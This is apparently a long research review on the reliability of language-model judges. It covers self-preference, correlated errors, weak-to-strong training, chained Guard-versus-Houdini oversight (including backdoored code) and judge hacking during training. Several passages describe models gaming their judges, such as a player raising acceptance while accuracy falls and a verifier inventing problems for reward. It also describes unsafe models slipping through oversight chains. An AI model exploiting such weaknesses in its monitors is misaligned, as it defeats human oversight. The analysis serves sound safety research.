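Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. It is the extreme case of favouring similar players, because the player has the judge's own writing style and beliefs. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to separate style from beliefs.

Their models answered multiple-choice questions about the long stories in QuALITY and gave a short reason for each choice. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's, shown in both orders. The researchers kept the pairs with exactly one right answer and focused on those in which the judge's own answer was wrong. Judges often did badly on these pairs, but this alone is weak evidence of favouritism, because a judge that always chose the answer it believed would get every one of them wrong, even if it couldn't tell which answer was its own.

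To test for recognition, Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This changed the style slightly but left the judge's belief alone. The table shows how often four of the judges then chose the right answer when their own was wrong:

| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
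| gpt-oss-20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |

The new words probably didn't make the answers worse. Human annotators found no difference in quality across 2,500 comparisons, and the change had much less effect on judges with no answer of their own in the comparison. So wording seems to have some effect on self-preference.

It is less clear whether replacing the words works by making it harder for judges to recognise their own answers. Across judges and pairs, recognising an answer correlated with preferring it, at 0.63 when the judge's own answer was wrong. But replacing the words lowered these four judges' recognition accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. Mistral Small improved the most as a judge, though it had correctly identified its own answers only 8% of the time before the words were replaced.

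Making a judge less likely to choose its own answer also lowers its accuracy when that answer is right. Over all cases, whether the judge's own answer was right or wrong, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three, with changes from −2.8 to +5.4 points.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the rival answer, so that both answers were in its own style. Self-preference increased, whereas it should have fallen further if style had been the main cause. They concluded that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. This is the same mechanism as in the matching rule, and it is hard to remove because a judge has to rely on its beliefs about what is correct.

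More precise marking criteria don't remove the bias either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. Using only criteria that an answer had failed, they divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own answers by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

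On simple instructions, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the excess was significant for only two. The ratios were much larger for code, reaching 20 for GPT-5. However, GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the tests, and when a judge makes so few mistakes, even a small absolute difference can produce a large ratio.

There is also an innocent explanation. Better programmers fail in ways that are harder to spot, so a strong judge might pass more of its own faulty code just because the code is difficult to judge. Pombal and colleagues therefore grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had marked them:

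| Judge | All programs | Hardest to judge | Next hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 6.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, difficulty explains at most part of the effect. For gpt-oss-120B, difficulty seems to explain nearly all of the effect among the programs that were hardest to judge. The remaining effect isn't necessarily favouritism, since a model that misreads a specification while writing a program may misread it again while judging.

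Self-preference can be large enough to change a ranking. On a medical chat benchmark without an answer key, Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges. GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The two Llama 4 models showed no self-preference. In the test with simple instructions, taking a majority vote of judges from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

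### Related models and preference leakage

A judge can also favour players trained on data it generated, according to a 2025 paper by Dawei Li and colleagues that Pombal and colleagues cite. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. It matters in practice because developers often train one model on another's outputs. A player trained on the judge's outputs can pick up the judge's phrasing and mistakes, and excluding the judge's own answers from the evaluation won't remove that advantage.

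Outsiders may not know which models are related. In the data that Kim and colleagues studied, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Choosing a judge from a different family is therefore an unreliable precaution. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma judge and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Using a second model from the Gemma family to check the first model's work didn't reduce the share of wrong verdicts. A developer would do better to measure how much the models' errors overlap on labelled questions than to rely on their names.

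### Confusing likeness with the capability gap

A weak judge can appear to favour itself just because it can't tell good answers from bad ones. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models judge one another's answers, and their own, on a scale from 1 to 10. These are the scores from three of the judges, along with the average of all five:

| Player | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | Average of five judges |
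|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.20 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.67 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 7.91 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 6.90 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 6.09 | 5.99 | 7.13 |

As a judge, Qwen ranked itself joint first, although the five judges together ranked it last. Zhu and colleagues consider this consistent with self-preference. But the scores Qwen gave are all within 0.15 points of one another, which is no more than the margin of error on each. A judge that gives every player about 8 will overrate the weakest player the most, which here is Qwen itself.

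The harshest scores in this test are also ambiguous. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Qwen 1.04 and 1.14 points below the five-judge average, and were milder towards each other. This could mean that strong judges are unfair to a player unlike themselves. However, the average includes high scores from Qwen itself (8.02) and from Llama (8.39). If Qwen's answers deserved about 6, GPT-5.2 and Claude were right and the weaker judges were too lenient. The study measures bias relative to the judges' average, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

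Its second benchmark, which simulates mental health support and scores players from 1 to 5, gives better evidence of self-preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored itself 4.84 and no other player above 3.39, a lead of 1.45 points. The five-judge average also put Claude first, but by only 0.50, and no other judge gave it a lead as large as 0.8. An inability to tell players apart can't explain this result, although Claude might conceivably have detected real differences that the other judges missed.

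CAPA doesn't fully separate similarity from capability, even though it adjusts for accuracy. A model that is 70% accurate and one that is 90% accurate must disagree on at least 20% of the questions, so the accuracy gap limits how similar they can be. The table shows the earlier example of a 70%-accurate judge that accepts only answers matching its own, using final answers to four-option questions.

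| Player's accuracy | Score if CAPA is 0 | Score if CAPA is 0.4 | Highest possible CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46% | 68% | 0.81 |
| 70% | 52% | 71% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 58% | 75% | 0.76 |
| 90% | 64% | 78% | 0.44 |
| 100% | 70% | Not possible | 0 |

A 60%-accurate player with a CAPA of 0.4 scores higher than a 90%-accurate player with a CAPA of 0. As a player's accuracy rises above the judge's, its highest possible CAPA falls, reaching zero for a perfect player. Low scores for dissimilar players may therefore reflect the judge's inability to follow better players.

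The effects of the capability gap and of resemblance are hardest to separate when the judge and player share a base model. When Kwan and colleagues used a copy of the untrained player as its judge, the gap started at zero and the models were as alike as possible. Training could then change both the gap and the resemblance, and a change in the judge's scores wouldn't show which was responsible. One check would be to add an unrelated judge of similar accuracy. If only the related judge's scores rose, shared errors would be a likely cause.

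Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, asked which shared errors are associated with biased verdicts. They compared 18 models and used three of them as judges. For each pair, they counted the questions both models failed and subtracted the number expected given the questions' difficulty. They gave more weight to easy questions, which two unrelated models are less likely to both fail.

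This measure had a rank correlation of 0.51 with over-approval on a separate set of questions and 0.44 on mathematics problems. A second measure, which counted unexpected matches between wrong options, did about equally well. Plain error correlation and simple agreement on wrong answers were not significantly related to over-approval. Kuai and colleagues didn't test CAPA itself, and they make no claim about what causes the bias.

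Their measure of over-approval may also partly reflect the player's capability. It compares how often a judge's approvals are correct for one player with how often they are correct for all players. If a judge always accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, about 94% of its approvals will be correct for a 90%-accurate player, but only 73% for a 60%-accurate one. The weaker player would seem to benefit from bias even though the judge treats both players identically. Weaker players also fail more questions, which gives them more opportunities to share failures with the judge.

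Accounting for likeness had little practical benefit. A simple majority vote of the three judges was 84.7% accurate. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised this to 88.1%. Also giving less weight to judges that shared errors with the player or with the other judges raised it only to 88.2%.

### Learning from a different supervisor

Likeness also matters when a weak model supplies training labels instead of verdicts. In weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced, a larger student model learns from a smaller supervisor's labels. The student often becomes more accurate than the supervisor, even though some labels are wrong. The usual explanation is that the labels bring out knowledge the student already had.

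Goel and colleagues proposed that the student also learns things the supervisor knows and it doesn't, which they call complementary knowledge. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. These are the average accuracies, calculated from the published gains:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
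| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling with all the supervisor's extra knowledge | 89.2% |

The "weak" supervisor was more accurate than the student at the start because it had already trained on the task. Estimating the capability gap from size or general ability would therefore have wrongly put the student ahead on these tasks.

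Students gained more when they were less like their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between CAPA and the gain. Controlling for the difference in accuracy weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still significant. Most of the raw relationship therefore seems to come from the accuracy gap, much as it did for the judges' scores.

To test for complementary knowledge more directly, Goel and colleagues examined test questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42.2% of these correctly. The researchers attribute this to knowledge from the supervisor, but some of it could be chance, since any two versions of a student will make somewhat different mistakes. On questions where the supervisor was wrong and the student trained on correct labels was right, the supervisor's students scored 71.9%,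 so bringing out the students' existing knowledge clearly mattered too.

### Are models' errors becoming more alike?

If capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, judges that can catch those mistakes will become harder to find. Goel and colleagues looked for this trend in 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, then calculated each model's average CAPA with models in the same group from other developers. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Question difficulty doesn't appear to explain it, because errors were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

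Greater confidence could raise CAPA even if the errors hadn't become more alike. But Kim and colleagues found a similar trend without using probabilities, by counting how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, pairs of models matched on 60% of these questions, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, they matched on 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

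More accurate models agreed with each other more often, even after the researchers controlled for shared developers. On the first leaderboard, their fitted equation predicts about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if both are one standard deviation above average. Sharing a company adds only 2 points. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company or an architecture mattered more than accuracy, and each added about 7 or 8 points.

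Mistakes in the answer keys could produce some of this trend. If a key marks the right answer as wrong, every model that solves the question will appear to make the same error. These questions are a tiny share of a weak model's apparent errors but could be a large share of a very strong model's.

Studies from 2026 confirm that current models from different developers share many errors, but they don't repeat the comparison across levels of ability. Kuai and colleagues found significant overlaps among GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between people. The comparison with people is only approximate, because the human figures come from earlier work and surprising events can make every sensible forecaster wrong in the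 same direction.

The largest of these studies, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), covers 67 models from 21 providers. In a subset of 15 models, the error correlation averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on a mixture of easier benchmarks. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing a model from another family therefore reduced the correlation only slightly.

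Pairwise measures such as CAPA can also miss failures that many models share. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the questions, and the errors of any two are unrelated. All three could be wrong together on 25% of the questions or on none, and the pairwise figures would be the same. Chen found that all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among their answers could be right on those problems. These shared failures made up 5.2% of the problems, compared with about 2% predicted from the models' pairwise correlations.

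Question format also matters. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, the share that every model failed rose to 12.7%. CAPA scores from multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often a judge and player will both be wrong when they must produce their own answers.

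## Can a chain of judges cover a gap too wide for one?

If a judge is too weak to oversee a player reliably, a developer could use nested oversight. The judge first checks a slightly stronger model. If that model passes, it checks a stronger one, and this continues until the last model to pass oversees the original player.

### Origins

The idea goes back to two 2018 proposals for training models on tasks that people can't evaluate unaided. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version. A person answers questions with a model's help, the model learns to imitate those joint answers, and the person then works with the improved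 model. Together they also check the model as it changes.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A user trains a first agent by giving feedback on its work. That agent helps the user evaluate a second agent, the second helps with a third, and so on. To train an agent to write a fantasy novel, for example, the user might rely on an assistant that summarises the plot and checks the grammar. Each assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the one it helps evaluate. The assistants' tasks also have to cover everything that matters, because training could push any unchecked aspect of the novel in an arbitrary direction.

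Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next. They suggested that if the errors stayed within bounds, one could argue, as in a proof by induction, that the whole series was aligned. But induction needs a step that always holds. If each of ten steps is 99% reliable and they fail independently, the chain is only about 90% reliable.

### Multiplying the steps

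Engels and colleagues modeled the chain mathematically. They left out the human user and the division into easier tasks, so each step is just a Guard overseeing a more capable Houdini. If the Guard succeeds, that Houdini becomes the next Guard.

Let G be the general gap between the first Guard and the final Houdini, and D the gap between their domain ratings. The chain has n equal steps, so each Houdini is G/n points more capable than its Guard. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If both the Guard line and the Houdini line have a slope of 1, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

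p(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n)

With these slopes, a Guard leads an equally capable Houdini by G − D points. If the Houdini is G/n points more capable, the lead falls to G − D − G/n. This lead is the same at every step, so the formula is a single probability raised to the power n.

Two games each have a general gap of 400 points. In the first, D is 0, so a Guard leads an equally capable Houdini by 400 points. In the second, D is 400, so a Guard and an equally capable Houdini are evenly matched.

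| Steps | D = 0: each step | D = 0: whole chain | D = 400: each step | D = 400: whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 24.0% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 31.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 84.9% | 52.0% | 36.0% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 30.6% | 44.3% | 0.03% |

Shorter steps are easier in both games, but a chain needs more of them. In the first game, two short steps would match a single long one if each succeeded 70.7% of the time, and they succeed more often than that. In the second game, each would need to succeed 30.2% of the time, but they succeed only 24.0% of the time.

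The difference comes from the Guard's advantage at equal ability. However short the steps become, a Guard can't do better than it would against a Houdini of its own level, so its success rate at each step is at most 91% in the first game and 50% in the second. In the second game, splitting the gap always lowers the chance of success. One step succeeds one time in 1 + 10 = 11, while two steps succeed one time in (1 + √10)² = 1 + 2√10 + 10, or about 17. The middle term is always positive, and longer chains add more such terms. The same argument applies when the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability.

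A chain may not help even a Guard with some advantage. At a 400-point gap, two steps beat one only if the Guard wins more than 73% of its games against an equally capable Houdini. Below about 241 points, a single step is best however large the Guard's advantage. The models that Engels and colleagues tested spanned only 274 points, so under this formula a chain could help only between models near opposite ends of that range.

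Engels and colleagues also worked out the best number of steps in three limiting cases:

- When the game strongly favours the Guard (D → −∞), the best number approaches G·ln(10)/400.
- When it strongly favours the Houdini (D → ∞), one step is best.
- When equally capable models are evenly matched (G = D), one step is exactly optimal.

The first result means that each step should cover about 174 points. When failures are rare, the chance of failing somewhere in a chain of n steps is roughly n times the chance of failing at one step. Adding steps increases n but lowers the chance of failing at each step, and the product is smallest when steps are about 174 points long. For a 400-point gap the formula gives 2.3 steps, and the best whole number is two. For 1,500 points it gives 8.6, and the best whole number is nine.

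Chains help most when the gap is wide and the game favours the Guard. Suppose G is 1,500 and D is 600, so a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini 99.4% of the time. One step would succeed about 3% of the time, and nine steps about 88%.

### When the slopes differ

When the slopes differ, the Guard's lead changes along the chain. It grows with each new Guard if the Guard line is steeper, but shrinks and may reverse if the Houdini line is steeper. The next table uses the three made-up games from earlier, in which a Guard with a general Elo of 1,200 leads an equally capable Houdini by 100 points. The final Houdini is now at 1,600.

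| Steps | Flat Houdini line | Steeper Guard line | Steeper Houdini line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 54% | 23% | 7% |
| 3 | 45% | 23% | 3% |

Only the game with the steeper Guard line benefits from a chain. When the Houdini line is completely flat, the final Houdini is no harder to oversee than a weak one, so the first step is as difficult as the whole task, and further steps only add chances to fail. The flat line in Debate was the most encouraging single-step result, but it also means a chain adds little there.

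Engels and colleagues found that the best number of steps rises with the gap in three of the four real games: Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, and one step is best for smaller and larger gaps. They suggest this is because Guards have the advantage at low ability and Houdinis overtake them at high ability.

### Predictions for a 400-point gap

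At a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues predict success rates of 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames, assuming the best number of steps in each game. That gap is close to the difference between Gemini Pro, released in late 2023 and rated 1,131 in their study, and Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the Text Arena in November 2026 with 1,527. If Arena's scale hasn't shifted, a chain covering 400 points would span about three years of progress. In a blog post on the paper, Engels and colleagues add that predicted success falls to almost zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

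A summary of the Engels and colleagues paper from the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions says that Debate looks "workable" and the other three games do not. This overstates the result for Debate, which is close to what guessing achieves in a single debate. Guessing would do much worse in a real chain, because two debates in a row, each decided by a coin flip, would both come out right only 25% of the time.

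A developer would also have to repeat the process for later generations of models. Engels and colleagues describe this with a half-life, the number of chains after which the chance of having had no failures drops to one half. If each chain succeeded 99% of the time, the half-life would be 69 chains, but at 51.7% it is about one chain.

### What the calculation leaves out

The experiments measured only single steps, and these figures come from combining those steps in a calculation. Splitting the gap makes each step shorter, but the chain still has to cover the whole gap, so any 400-point chain must include at least one model outside the tested range.

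Winning a game is also not the same as completing a step in the chain. In Backdoor Code, the Guard can win by spotting the flaw that the Houdini has hidden. That is useful because it shows the Houdini can't be trusted, but the next step needs a trustworthy model. To get one, the developer would have to retrain the caught model or find another, and none of the games measured how well that works.

Retraining brings its own risk if the developer keeps submitting new versions until one passes. Suppose every version is unsafe and the Guard catches each one 76% of the time, independently. By the third attempt, there is a 56% chance that an unsafe version has passed.

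The calculation treats the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependencies between steps in real oversight could make errors compound or cancel out. Surprisingly, some kinds of dependence would help. Take the two-step chain in which each step succeeds 76% of the time:

| How the failures relate | Both steps succeed |
|---|---|
| They always occur together | 76.0% |
| They are independent | 57.7% |
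| They never occur together | 51.9% |

Failures that occur together spoil fewer chains, because a chain with two failures is no worse off than a chain with one.

An approved model may also have picked up its Guard's blind spots by learning from the Guard's verdicts, and could then pass them to the model it oversees. A judge that shares a player's mistakes is less likely to notice them, so the later steps would be less reliable than games between unrelated models suggest. In the two-step example, the chain loses its advantage over a single step if the second step's success rate falls from 76% to below 66%.

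Shared errors also make it harder to strengthen a weak step by adding judges. If two judges each miss 24% of unsafe models and their misses are independent, only about 6% will get past both. Using two such judges at each step would raise the chain's success from 58% to 89%, ignoring false alarms. If the judges miss the same models, the second judge adds nothing. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), for example, a judge called Jev made 83 confident errors on items that three language models had also judged, and the three models' median verdict repeated 82 of them. Some of these may be errors in the labels rather than the verdicts, but extra judges would not help show which. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that recursive reward modelling and debate may fail because neither has a good way of combining correlated evidence.

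The calculation treats one bad approval early in the chain as total failure, which is too pessimistic if a person or an outside audit might catch the mistake later. However, the developer may not see that anything has gone wrong. An unsafe model that has become the Guard could approve the next model, and every later step would appear to succeed.

### Critiques of critiques

Other researchers have tested chains in which each level reviews the one below. These experiments have no Houdini trying to win, so they can't test the 400-point predictions. They do show whether higher levels correct mistakes or pass them on.

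*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer. At the first level, a critic reads two answers to a question, compares them and gives its own answer. At the second level, another critic reads the two answers and two first-level critiques. A third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques. One result takes about as much effort as three plain answers at the first level, five at the second and seven at the third.

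The first experiments used people at every level, with 32 graduates answering 64 multiple-choice questions per task. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% for plain answers to 82.5%, 90.6% and 93.8% at the three levels. On an English reading test, it rose from 49.1% to 58.1%, 60.9% and 67.2%.

Much of this gain comes from extra effort. With equal effort, second-level critiques beat a majority vote of first-level critiques by an average of only 1.6 points across five tasks, or one question in 64. Third-level critiques beat an equal-effort vote of second-level critiques by 2.6 points in mathematics and 4.2 in English, which is still only two or three questions in 64.

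The most relevant experiment for a weak judge used people to review Qwen2.5 models on harder questions, where the models did better than the people:

| Task and model | Person alone | Model alone | Person reading answers | Person reading critiques | Person reading critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
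| English, 7B | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Reading the model's answers raised people's accuracy by 9 to 33 points and put them slightly ahead of the model. The next level improved three of the four results, and the level after that made three of the four worse. If each task again had 64 questions, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so all the changes after the first level could be noise. Wen and colleagues call the results promising for human oversight. They are promising for a single level of review, but they give little evidence that a longer chain lets people oversee a stronger model.

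With models at every level, critiques mostly struggled to beat the original answers. The researchers then looked more closely at questions that a model had usually got wrong. This table shows how often a Qwen2.5 14B critic was right, depending on the two results it was reviewing:

| Results under review | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.9% |
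| One right, one wrong | 55.5% | 55.7% | 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

The critic almost always accepted an answer that both results shared, and was only slightly better than a coin flip when one was right and the other wrong. A critic that always accepted agreement and otherwise flipped a coin would be just as accurate as the level below it, so adding more levels would not improve the result.

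The last row comes closest to directly testing what happens after an early mistake. Once both results were wrong, the next level rarely recovered. Gemma 2 9B recovered in 13.6% of these cases at the first level, but in only 4.8% at the second and 2.7% at the third. Perhaps a mistake looks more convincing after two critics have endorsed it. It is also possible that only the hardest questions still have two wrong results at the higher levels.

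### Training a judge of judges

These models had no special training in reviewing critiques, and training seems to matter. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) calls a model that evaluates other judgments a "meta-judge" and describes bias in meta-judges as an open question.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a short chain of this kind to judge mathematical proofs. A verifier lists the problems in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the problems. The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. Mathematicians supplied the training labels for both models.

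When the reward included the meta-verifier's score, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier measured this improvement, and the verifier had been trained to score well with it. Zhou's experiment showed that a player can learn to get higher scores from its judge without getting better at the task.

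The stronger evidence comes from using the chain to label new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on every analysis that reported a problem. If the vote upheld enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a genuine problem, the proof received full marks. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments in spot checks. Mathematicians graded the final model's proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition and gave them 118 points out of 120.

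So a second level of review can be useful when experts have trained it and doubtful cases can leave the chain. But this chain had only two levels, and the developers built all its models from the same base model. It didn't have to extend oversight from a weak model to a much stronger one.

### Passing supervision up through larger models

A chain of weak-to-strong training can cross a gap too wide for a single teacher, because each student becomes the teacher of a larger one. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with two intermediate sizes between the first supervisor and the final student. When the smallest model taught larger ones directly, accuracy levelled off as the gap grew, but with the intermediate models it kept rising. Burns and colleagues still concluded that this simple method would not be enough to align models much smarter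 than their supervisors.

Two 2026 studies repeated the comparison and reached opposite results. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, also used chess puzzles, with Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They added a filter at each step, a small network that reads the teacher's internal activations and estimates whether its answer is correct. The student learns only from the answers that the filter trusts most. These are the final accuracies of the 14-billion-parameter student:

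| Training | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the 0.6B model | 38.1% | 44.1% |
| Through a chain of models | 39.1% | 48.2% |

The chain added 4.1 points with the filter but only 1.0 without it. The filtered chain also beat training on the same number of correct answers, which gave 40.0%. This can happen because the filter also changes which puzzles the student sees. In the direct version, replacing the teacher's moves with the official solutions on the selected puzzles made little difference (43.6% instead of 44.1%), so most of the benefit came from selecting the puzzles.

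The filter needs puzzles with known answers for training, so this chain relied on answers from outside the chain. A developer might not have such answers for tasks beyond human ability.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, found in mathematics no benefit from a chain. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against an answer key, then used it to teach larger models. Each student wrote its own solutions, and the teacher scored them token by token. In the chains, the best version of each student became the next teacher.

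| Student | Taught directly by the 0.5B model | Taught through a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7B | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14B | 77.7% | 76.8% |

The differences are small and come from single training runs, so any one of them could be due to chance. But every chain did worse than direct teaching, and the longer chains ended slightly lower than the shorter ones. Three more chains with a different training objective showed the same pattern.

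The more accurate model was not a better teacher either. The 1.5B model in the chain was right on 53.0% of the test problems, compared with 39.8% for the 0.5B model that had taught it, yet its own 3B student did slightly worse. Narrowing the capability gap at that step had not improved the supervision. Bao and colleagues suggest that each stage may pass on only some of what the first expert had learned.

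The two studies differ in task and training method as well as in filtering, so they don't prove that a chain works because of the filter. Still, the only large gain from a chain came when something other than the previous model checked what that model passed on. Bao and colleagues also warn that a chain may amplify a teacher's biases or unsafe behavior even as accuracy improves, which a test of final answers might not reveal.

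## How can the gap be tracked while players train against a judge?

Training changes the player, so a capability gap measured beforehand goes out of date. The player may get better at the task, at winning the judge's approval, or both, and the two skills can improve at very different rates.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics, using the verdicts of a frozen 3-billion-parameter judge as the reward. Over 150 training steps, the judge's acceptance rate for the player's answers to new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while the share of those answers that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. If each accepted answer counts as a win over the judge, the player gained about 350 Elo points. Its accuracy, converted in the same way, fell by nearly 70 points.

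### What to record at each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the player saved during training. Four measurements at each checkpoint help to separate real progress from a judge falling behind:

- the player's win rate before the training judge, or the share of its answers that the judge accepts
- the player's accuracy on held-out problems with known answers
- the verdicts of a stronger judge that plays no part in training
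- the training judge's own accuracy on the player's current answers.

The last measurement needs fresh labels because the player's mistakes change as it trains. For the same reason, error rates measured on the untrained player can't reliably correct later scores.

The figures in this table are invented. Two training runs start from the same player, and the training judge's verdicts are identical in both.

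| Checkpoint | Training judge accepts | Correct on known items | Stronger judge accepts | Training judge's accuracy | Training judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of both runs | 60% | 50% | 53% | 80% | 0.61 |
| Run A, midway | 66% | 60% | 62% | 82% | 0.62 |
| Run A, end | 72% | 70% | 70% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Run B, midway | 66% | 52% | 55% | 76% | 0.53 |
| Run B, end | 72% | 50% | 53% | 68% | 0.40 |

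Run A is real progress, and in run B the judge is falling behind. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues used to follow the judge in the DeepMind training loop:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN)/√((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the number of right answers it rejects, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, and FP the number of wrong answers it accepts. The result is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels, so it is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one.

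The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more useful here than accuracy. In run A, the judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones throughout. Its accuracy still rises, because a growing share of the answers are right and it classifies those more accurately, but its MCC barely changes. In run B, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects falls from 70% to 46%.

If a task has no answer key, the stronger judge's verdicts may be the only outside check, but that judge can share the training judge's weaknesses. Wang had a Llama model re-score wrong answers that had fooled the Qwen judges. Those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled Llama, but some that had fooled the two larger ones also fooled Llama.

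The player's accuracy also has to be measured the same way each time. In Wang's experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of 12 pairings of player and judge, but the players were sampling those answers at random. For the pairing described above, 50 steps of training raised accuracy on held-out problems by 13 points when answers were randomly sampled. When the model chose the most likely word at each step, accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. The model was giving its preferred answer more consistently, with no detectable improvement in that answer.

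When a player's accuracy stays flat under a judge, a control run with rewards based on an answer key helps explain why. In Wang's control, a 1.5-billion-parameter player improved by 5.4 points, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The smaller player's gain of 2.2 points was not significant, so it might not have improved much even with a perfect judge.

### Persuasiveness and judge accuracy

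Before researchers had much success in training debaters, they compared debaters of different strengths. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made 20 debaters from four models, partly by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the most persuasive. The debaters argued about QuALITY stories that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, couldn't read. Elo ratings fitted to the judge's choices measured persuasiveness without an answer key.

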